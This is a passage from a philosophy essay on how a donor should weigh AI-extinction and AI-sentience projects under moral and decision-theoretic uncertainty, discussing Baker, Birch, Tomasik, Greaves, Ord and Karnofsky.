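Knowledge-first decision theory excludes possibilities that we know to be false, even if we have some credence in them. People can know something without being certain of it. Most people know what they had for breakfast, for example, but would not bet their lives on it to win a penny. According to Baker, supporters can say that Pascal should keep his wallet because he knows the mugger has no magical powers. They don't need a numerical threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

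Baker accepts this for the mugger but not for every moral theory with enormous stakes. Some theories forbid murder absolutely, which we might interpret as making it infinitely bad. Longtermism implies that many present choices are extremely important. Baker thinks we do not know that all such theories are false.

He also considers "amplified" versions of moral theories, which recommend the same acts for the same reasons but multiply the stakes. An amplified theory is as simple as the original and explains our moral judgements equally well, so we have little except intuition for judging which is true. By contrast, the hypothesis that the mugger is lying explains what we see much better than the hypothesis that he has magical powers.

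Another of his arguments relies on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. If you glance at a hall that contains exactly 50 people and judge that there are at least 50, you do not know it, because you could easily have made the same judgement about 49. Suppose we call an amplified theory fanatical if it multiplies the stakes by at least 1,000. If we reject a theory that multiplies them by exactly 1,000, we would probably also have rejected one that multiplies them by 999.9999, which might have been true, so we do not know that the first theory is false. This argument only covers theories near the boundary. We might still know that a theory that multiplies the stakes by 10^50 is false, so Baker's point about the lack of evidence is more important.

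We can also ask whether anyone knows that digital systems cannot feel. We may know that a pocket calculator does not suffer, but a philosopher who thinks that only living tissue can feel has no independent way to check this view, and might find it just as convincing if it were false. Even if the philosopher is right, the belief hardly seems to be knowledge. Knowledge-first decision theory would then keep the sentience project in the calculation at its full credence of 0.1.

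It would probably keep the extinction project too. Many philosophers deny that we can know a lottery ticket will lose before the draw, however low its chance of winning. If they are right, a donor does not know that a one-in-a-million project will fail to make the difference. The donor could ignore the project only if they knew it would fail, for example because its safety method could never work.

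### Evidential standards without numbers

We could ask whether the evidence is good enough to require a response, instead of choosing a probability and then discounting it. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions against them. He calls a system an "investigation priority" if it does not yet qualify but further research might change that, and human activity could put it at risk.

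Birch looks for theories with enough evidence behind them to take seriously in practice, even though scientists disagree about which is right. He sets no minimum probability. The strictest of these theories limit sentience to primates, while the most generous allow it in any animal whose brain does the same work as the vertebrate midbrain, which could include insects. Birch excludes the view that the spinal cord can feel by itself, and notes that courts rightly ignore such speculation when doctors want to switch off a brain-dead patient's life support.

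Birch thinks that when a system is a sentience candidate, we must consider precautions in proportion to the risk. He would let informed panels of citizens judge what is proportionate. They could decide on a ban, a small change in practice, or no action.

Birch's standard could apply to AI systems with little intelligence. If researchers copied an insect's brain neuron by neuron and the copy behaved like the insect, he would count it as a sentience candidate. He would also take a simple program with a global workspace seriously, though he finds this counterintuitive. He is more cautious about what language models say, because a model trained on human descriptions of feelings can imitate signs of sentience without being sentient. He recommends looking instead for evidence in how a system processes information.

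Lakhany objects that this framework cannot both guide action and remain neutral about the nature of consciousness. Birch treats biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position, but his criteria exclude plants and single-celled organisms. The criteria would be useless if they included these organisms, but leaving them out seems to reject biopsychism. Birch replies that a biopsychist can admit that the evidence is currently too weak to guide policy. This is a sensible compromise, but it is not neutral, because it gives priority to theories that scientists know how to test.

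A more detailed standard for animals uses eight criteria, such as whether an animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, tends its wounds, or seeks painkillers when injured. It calls for precautions if scientists are highly confident that a group of animals meets at least five. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) defends this threshold by comparing insects with birds. When the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds in 1970, birds would have met only three of the criteria with high confidence on the evidence then available. Adult flies and cockroaches now meet six. The paper argues that if protecting birds was right, caution about these insects is also reasonable.

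The comparison is less persuasive if people had good reasons to think that birds could feel before anyone tested them. Fischer and colleagues reply that this belief was weaker at the time, when many psychologists avoided talking about animal minds. They also suggest ways to reduce false alarms:

- treating evidence that an animal lacks a trait differently from a lack of evidence
- giving more weight to better criteria and stronger studies
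- using evolutionary relationships to decide which species a finding applies to

The first two suggestions would also help with AI, but the third would not, because AI systems did not inherit their traits from a common ancestor with animals.

We can use these standards to decide whether a possibility deserves attention, but not how much money it should get. We could create a similar standard for existential risk by asking whether catastrophe is a realistic possibility and whether there is enough evidence to design precautions. Both stakes in the running example might pass, and the donor would still have to choose between the two projects. In *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, Shriver recommends precautionary standards for basic protections. Such standards seem more useful for writing laws, which need a clear line, than for dividing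 a budget, which requires comparing the options.

### Is it better to pay for research?

Poor grounding matters even to someone who maximises expected value, because research can improve a poorly grounded probability. Suppose a donor can fund only one of the two projects, each with an expected value of 10^10, but can first learn for certain whether the AI systems can feel. If they can, which has a probability of 0.1, the donor will fund the sentience project and prevent 10^11 units of suffering. Otherwise, the donor will fund the extinction project. The information raises the expected value of the donation from 10^10 to 0.1 × 10^11 + 0.9 × 10^10 = 1.9 × 10^10. This gain of 9 × 10^9 is almost as large as either project's expected value.

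Less conclusive research can also be valuable. The table assumes, as before, a 0.5 chance that the systems have a suitable architecture and a 0.2 credence that systems with that architecture can feel. It adds an imperfect test that 60 percent of sentient systems and 20 percent of other systems would pass.

| What the donor learns | Expected value of the donation | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
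| Nothing | 10^10 | 0 |
| The result of the imperfect test | 1.36 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^9 |
| Whether the systems have the architecture | 1.5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 |
| Whether that architecture can feel | 1.8 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^9 |
| Whether the systems can feel | 1.9 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^9 |

Learning about the architecture resolves only the empirical part of the uncertainty, yet it is worth half as much as a whole project. Learning whether a system with that architecture can feel is worth more, but may be impossible. Birch does not expect further research to settle what is sentient, because the disagreements and methodological problems are too deep. He told 80,000 Hours that we need ways of managing this uncertainty instead of pretending we can resolve it. Research can still show which systems have a global workspace or whether a sign of sentience is mere imitation.

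Research on existential risk is similarly limited, because engineers can test a safety method on today's AI systems but can't be sure it will work on much more capable ones. The value of testing depends on why the extinction project's chance of success is small. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that its method works and would lower the risk by one in 100,000, and a 0.9 chance that it does nothing. Finding out which is true would again be worth 9 × 10^9. But if the method is known to work and one donation buys very little of it, the donor would learn nothing from the test.

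The value of research also depends on whether it could change the decision. If the extinction project had an expected value of 10^12, the donor would choose it even if they knew that the AI systems could feel, so learning this would not affect that choice. Research also takes time, during which AI systems might suffer or a chance to prevent a catastrophe might pass. It can increase the danger too, for example by showing companies how to build conscious machines.

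Where these costs are small, it is better to fund research into a poorly grounded probability than to reduce it automatically. Anyone who discounts a 0.1 credence before investigating assumes it is too high, although research might show that it is too low. Cheap precautions can help in the meantime, and Fischer and colleagues argue that these need less evidence than expensive ones. Birch proposes licensing companies whose work might create sentience candidates and requiring them to fund a code of good practice where none exists.

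## What if one is unsure which moral theory, or which decision rule, is right?

Research can show a donor more about how an AI system works, but it may never settle how much the system's suffering matters or whether value has an upper limit. Donors who are unsure about these questions still have to choose which projects to fund. They might average over the possible answers, as they do when they are unsure about facts, but averaging requires a common scale. Someone unsure whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can assume that a life is worth the same either way. Two moral theories may have no common unit of value, and the project that ranks highest can then depend on which unit the donor chooses.

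### The two-envelope problem

One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever one you hold, the other seems equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much, which averages 1.25 times the amount in yours. You therefore seem to have a reason to switch, and then the same reason to switch back.

A similar puzzle arises if a digital mind is equally likely to count for ten humans or for a tenth of one. On average, it counts for (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05 humans. But if we use digital minds as the unit instead, a human counts for either a tenth of a digital mind or ten of them. That also averages 5.05, which implies that a digital mind counts for only 1/5.05, or about 0.2, of a human.

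So far, the running example has treated a unit of AI suffering as equal to a human life. If the unit is equally likely to count for ten lives or a tenth of one, each project can look about five times as valuable as the other, depending on whether we measure value in human lives or in units of AI suffering.

| What we use as the unit | Extinction project | Sentience project |
|---|---|---|
| A human life | 10^10 | 5.05 × 10^10 |
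| A unit of AI suffering | 5.05 × 10^10 | 10^10 |

Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, illustrates the problem with a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. In the example, an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, and we give equal credence to counting all individuals equally and to counting them by their neurons. Helping the elephants is then either twice or half as good as helping the human, so it seems better on average. But helping the human is also either twice or half as good as helping the elephants, so that seems better on average too.

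Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem when we are uncertain only about the facts. Suppose we care about one measurable thing, such as how fast neurons fire in the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, and we know that a human scores 1. If two elephants together score either 0.5 or 2 with equal probability, their expected score is 1.25 and we should favour them. The argument for switching back to the human fails because it ignores how much we would gain or lose in each case.

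The same solution works for digital minds. If we know how much welfare a human life contains and are unsure only about the machine's, we should use human units, and the sentience project is worth five times as much. If we are unsure about both, the answer may differ. Suppose it is equally likely that a human life is worth 1 and a unit of AI suffering 10, or the reverse. Each then averages 5.5, so the projects tie.

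When we are unsure which moral theory is right, we have no fixed unit for comparing the theories' values. Suppose that two elephants together matter half as much as a human on one theory and twice as much on another. If the human counts as 1 on both theories, the elephants average 1.25, so they matter more. But we can multiply all of a theory's values by 1,000 without changing what it recommends. If we do this to the first theory, the human averages 500.5 and the elephants 251, so the human matters more. Tomasik concludes that there is no correct scaling, so we should not average moral weights, although we may average estimates of the facts about sentience.

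If Ana is a realist about consciousness, she can therefore multiply the stakes, as usual, by her credence of 0.1 that the AI systems can feel. If she is an illusionist, her doubt is moral, and she faces the two-envelope problem.

Open Philanthropy faced this problem too in 2018, when deciding how to divide its money between humans and animals. If a human life is the unit, a chicken's life counts for either more than 1 percent of a human's or nothing, and with just over 10 percent credence in the first view, Open Philanthropy would probably spend a great deal on chickens. If a chicken's life is the unit, a human's counts for either fewer than 100 chickens' or an astronomical number, and with just over 10 percent credence in the astronomical number, it would prioritize humans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, found the human unit more intuitive because more seems to be at stake in the world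 if animals matter, but he saw no clear principle for choosing it.

A donor might similarly have a credence of 0.1 that AI suffering matters as much as human suffering, and 0.9 that it does not matter at all. In human units, the sentience project keeps its expected value of 10^10. If the donor instead measures value in units of AI suffering, a human life has unlimited value on the second view, so the extinction project has the higher expected value however many AI systems the sentience project helps.

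### Can theories share a scale?

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe three ways to compare value across theories.

- **By content:** We find something that both theories value in the same way, and use it as the unit.
- **By structure:** We normalise the theories, as in variance voting. A simpler version is the zero-one rule, under which the worst option on each theory scores 0 and the best scores 1.
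- **On a universal scale:** We assume that each theory already assigns absolute amounts of value. Amplified versions of a theory, which only multiply the stakes, then need credences of their own.

The zero-one rule produces a tie between the elephants and the human. Tomasik rejects it as a general solution because it can favour selfishness. Someone may be unsure whether to count only their own welfare or that of all animals, and their own is much easier to bring close to its maximum.

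Another proposal holds the value of human experience fixed and compares other experiences with it. We know directly how bad our own pain is, and we can treat our doubt about other minds as doubt about how their experiences compare with ours. This supports measuring value in human units, which favors the sentience project. However, a digital mind reasoning the same way would start from its own pain and could conclude that humans matter five times as much as it does. It would be strange if the better project depended on who was choosing.

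### The same problem for existential risk

Population ethics raises the same difficulty. Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people whose welfare averages 50 with one of 16 people whose welfare averages 25. Total welfare is 200 in the smaller population and 400 in the larger. Someone with equal credence in the total view and in the view that only the average counts might calculate that the larger population is better by ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But if we multiply the average view's values by a million, the same calculation makes the smaller population far better.

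The donor from earlier sections has a credence of 0.1 in the total view and 0.9 in the view that only people already alive count. We assumed that saving a life is equally good on both views. If we assume instead that extinction is equally bad on both, the malaria programme that saves 10,000 people overtakes the extinction project.

| What we treat as equal on both views | Extinction project | Malaria programme |
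|---|---|---|
| The value of saving a life | About 10^9 lives | 10^4 lives |
| The badness of extinction | 1 millionth of an extinction prevented | 1.125 millionths |

The malaria programme does so well in the second row because, if only the eight billion people now alive count, saving 10,000 of them is worth 1/800,000 as much as preventing extinction.

The first assumption is more natural, because both views can agree on how good it is for a living person to live longer and disagree only about whether future people also count. Greaves and Ord use a similar pair of views to illustrate comparison by content.

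Greaves and Ord show, however, that once we fix a scale, averaging across theories eventually gives the total view's answer on extinction risk as the number of possible future lives grows, even if we have very little credence in that view. On the total view, the loss from extinction keeps growing, while on the rival views they consider, the reasons for accepting the risk never exceed a fixed limit. Our donor would have to shrink the total view's values by a factor of more than about 550,000 before the malaria programme ranked higher. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject averaging.

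### Doubt about the rule itself

People can also be unsure whether to put a ceiling on value. In Baker's earlier example, expected value favoured option B because of a fanatical theory with a credence of 0.00001, but a rule with a ceiling of 100 favoured option A. To handle uncertainty about which rule is correct, Baker treats each rule's result as the strength of the reason for choosing an option.

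| | Uncapped rule | Capped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option B, worth a million on the fanatical theory | 15 | 5 |
| Option B, worth an infinite amount on the fanatical theory | Infinite | 5 |

If we have equal credence in the rules and average the results, B beats A by 10 to 9.985. If B is worth a billion on the fanatical theory, a credence of about 1 in 2,000 in the uncapped rule is enough for B to beat A. If B is worth an infinite amount, any credence above zero is enough.

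Baker argues that people who favour the ceiling must explain why they can ignore a rule on which so much more is at stake. He does not conclude that we should choose B, because we have no accepted theory of how to handle doubt about decision rules. He compares his argument with one that some philosophers make about evidential decision theory and its rival, causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. They argue that when much more is at stake on the evidential theory, we should sometimes follow it even if we think the causal theory is more likely to be right.

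The same can happen in the running example. If humanity's future could hold 10^20 lives instead of 10^16, a donor who is almost sure of a ceiling of 10^12 would need only about a 1 in 10,000 credence in the uncapped rule to prefer the extinction project.

### Does fanaticism win by default?

One defender of fanaticism argues that anyone who is unsure about these rules should mostly behave like a fanatic. Suppose you think it equally likely that value has a limit and that it has none, and you can choose one of three offers.

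| Offer | When it can pay | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | If value has a limit | 50,000 units of value |
| Large | If value has no limit | 10 billion units of value |
| Long shot | If value has no limit | A 1 in 10^100 chance of infinite value |

The large offer seems better than the modest one because it offers far more value with the same probability. If value has no limit, the long shot has infinite expected value, so it seems better than the large offer. If "better than" is transitive, the long shot is also better than the modest offer. The argument extends to people who are unsure whether to ignore small probabilities. Even a credence of 1 in 10 billion in fanaticism is supposed to be enough to favor the long shot, since any chance of infinite value still outweighs any finite value.

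Someone might object that the first comparison assumes the two theories measure value on a shared scale. If value has a limit of 50,001 units, the modest offer provides almost all the value there could be, and it is unclear why 10 billion units on another theory should be worth more. The fanatic can answer that we need only compare particular outcomes, and that helping 10 trillion people if value has no limit is surely better than helping 10,000 if it has one. This is plausible, but it relies on intuition to compare theories that may have no common unit.

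Baker's table has the same weakness. If we multiply all the capped rule's results by 1,000, it still ranks A above B, but with equal credence in the two rules, A now beats B by about 4,990 to 2,508. When B is worth an infinite amount, no such rescaling can make A win, so defenders of the capped rule would have to deny that the two rules share a scale.

Whether we prefer the long shot to the large offer depends on how we handle doubt about decision rules. Someone who also ignores tiny probabilities when weighing the rules themselves will reject the long shot, even if they have some credence in fanaticism. Similarly, we could cap the results in Baker's table at 100. An infinite stake would then count as 100, and B would rank higher only if our credence in the uncapped rule were above about 5 percent.

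The fanatic can ask how sure we are that a ceiling belongs at this higher level, and then at the level above that. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people may need a theory for such higher-order doubt. But the regress does not show that fanaticism wins, because the result depends mostly on what each side already assumes. People who average without a ceiling at the last level they consider will get the fanatical answer, while using a ceiling there can avoid it.

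Baker suggests that the regress might stop if the correct decision theory applies to us whether or not we believe it. People unsure which rule is right should then follow the right one, and there is no further rule for hedging. He calls this view hard externalism about decision theory. To combine it with hedging between moral theories, we would have to explain why moral doubt affects what we should do but doubt about the decision rule does not. One possible explanation is that nobody can act without using some rule, so hedging has to end somewhere. But this does not tell a donor which rule to use. Greaves and Ord call the corresponding view about population ethics "singularly unhelpful" to people in this predicament.

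Accepting fanaticism might not help either project, since a consistent fanatic would pursue infinite value instead. Baker thinks this pursuit would lead from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism.

### Separate budgets

Another response is to divide the money instead of adding up value across theories. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) recommends putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview can combine doubts about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty.

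One of Karnofsky's arguments for dividing a budget among worldviews still uses expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. Suppose also that spending the whole budget on one worldview does only twice as much good as spending a tenth of it. Spending everything on the best worldview then achieves 10 units of good, while dividing the budget equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky accepts that this argument probably fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the others, as it may be when 10^16 lives are at stake.

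His other argument does not require a common scale. In it, people with different values do not yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever becomes rich should spend some money on each person's most important causes, because the rich person would lose relatively little and the others could gain a great deal.

Separate budgets also keep a foundation from passing up unusually good opportunities. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a grant that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. The grant would be 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best ordinary charities for people but, on some assumptions, less than half as cost-effective as freeing hens from cages. On those assumptions, a foundation that compared everything on one scale would turn the grant down. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to devote at least half of its money to humanity's long-term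 future and about a tenth to straightforward charity.

Karnofsky suggested giving somewhat more money to worldviews on which more is at stake, and imagining deals between worldviews. For example, supporters of long-term and short-term causes might agree in advance to increase the long-term budget if the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation turns out to be high, and to cut it if the risk turns out to be low.

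### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and suggest compromises. They negotiate as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the parliament never adopts an option that almost all the delegates oppose.

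In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 percent in one that also counts vertebrates, 10 percent in one that counts all animals and 20 percent in one that forbids eating pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament's delegates to settle on the curry, because none of them would strongly object to it. The parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory does not gain delegates by treating every decision as enormously important.

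Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a formula for compromise. For each option, we calculate how much better it is on each theory than a starting point, such as the worst result on that theory. We raise each gain to the power of our credence in the theory, multiply the results and choose the option with the highest product. With two theories, we maximise

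(gain on theory 1)^p₁ × (gain on theory 2)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are our credences. Multiplying one theory's values by 1,000 multiplies the product for every option by the same amount, so it does not change the choice.

Suppose two moral theories recommend different uses for $100 million, and each extra dollar does as much good as the last. If our credences in them are 0.1 and 0.9, we allot x million dollars to the first theory and the rest to the second, choosing x to maximise x^0.1 × (100 − x)^0.9. This gives x = 10, so each theory gets a share of the money equal to our credence in it. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) starts with this division and imagines representatives of the theories bargaining over how to use their shares. According to Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like this way, although no earlier account of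 moral uncertainty supported it.

Both the parliament and the bargain can give different answers depending on how many decisions we consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to prevent extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters much more. Under the bargaining formula, she should toss a coin for each choice if she makes them separately. If she makes them together, she should let the two people die and donate to prevent extinction, which follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory.

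Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value across theories. One reason is that, under the bargaining formula, dividing the fund 10 to 90 is no better than a lottery that gives all of it to one side with probability 0.1 and to the other with probability 0.9. People who want to divide their donations usually would not be equally happy with such a lottery.

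### Is sentience a fact or a worldview?

The bargaining formula uses ordinary expected value for factual doubt within each theory, and favours compromise only between theories. How much money a cause receives can therefore depend on whether our doubt about it concerns the facts or which theory is right.

Suppose a donor who accepts the total view has $100 million to divide between extinction and sentience projects. A million dollars buys one extinction project or two sentience projects, so sentience work has twice the expected value per dollar. In both areas, each extra dollar does as much good as the last. The donor has a credence of 0.1 that the AI systems can feel. The table shows how much the donor gives to sentience projects if they treat this as doubt about a fact, or as doubt between a worldview on which the systems matter and one on which they do not.

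| Method | Sentience is a fact | Sentience is a worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value across everything, in human units | $100 million | $100 million |
| Equal budgets | $100 million | $50 million |
| Budgets in proportion to credence | $100 million | $10 million |
| Moral parliament | $100 million | $10 million if the delegates agree to divide the fund, otherwise nothing |
| Bargaining formula | $100 million | $10 million |

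In the middle column, the donor has only one worldview, so there is no bargaining and the whole fund goes to the projects with the higher expected value per dollar. In the last column, separate budgets limit what the AI systems can receive. If each sentience project helped a thousand times as many systems, they would still get only $10 million under the bargaining formula. But separate budgets also protect them. If extinction projects instead had twice the expected value per dollar, the systems would receive nothing in the middle column, but still $10 million under the bargaining formula in the last.

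Equal budgets also make the result depend on how we count worldviews. If we split the worldview that excludes AI systems into a religious version and a secular one, the systems' share falls from a half to a third. Budgets proportional to credence avoid this problem, because the credences in the two versions add up to the original 0.9.

It is often unclear which column applies. A realist would put Ana's doubt in the middle column, and an illusionist would put it in the last. The distinction matters less in Karnofsky's approach, because his worldviews can include doubts about facts and methods. Open Philanthropy's human-centred worldview, for example, could rest on special obligations to humans or on distrust of rough estimates of moral weight. Karnofsky saw little room for a version based on confidence that animals are not conscious. Someone who distrusts every estimate of AI sentience could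 likewise ask for a budget that excludes AI systems, even if they think there is a fact about what the systems feel.

The same question arises for existential risk. Suppose another donor is dividing $100 million between malaria programmes and projects to prevent extinction, each costing $1 million. If the donor accepts the total view but thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that humanity will last long enough for 10^16 lives, each extinction project is worth at least 10^9 lives and the whole fund goes to preventing extinction. If the donor is sure that humanity will last that long but has a credence of only 0.1 in the total view, each extinction project is again worth about 10^9 lives in expectation. But if the donor divides the budget among moral theories in proportion to credence, preventing extinction receives only $10 million.
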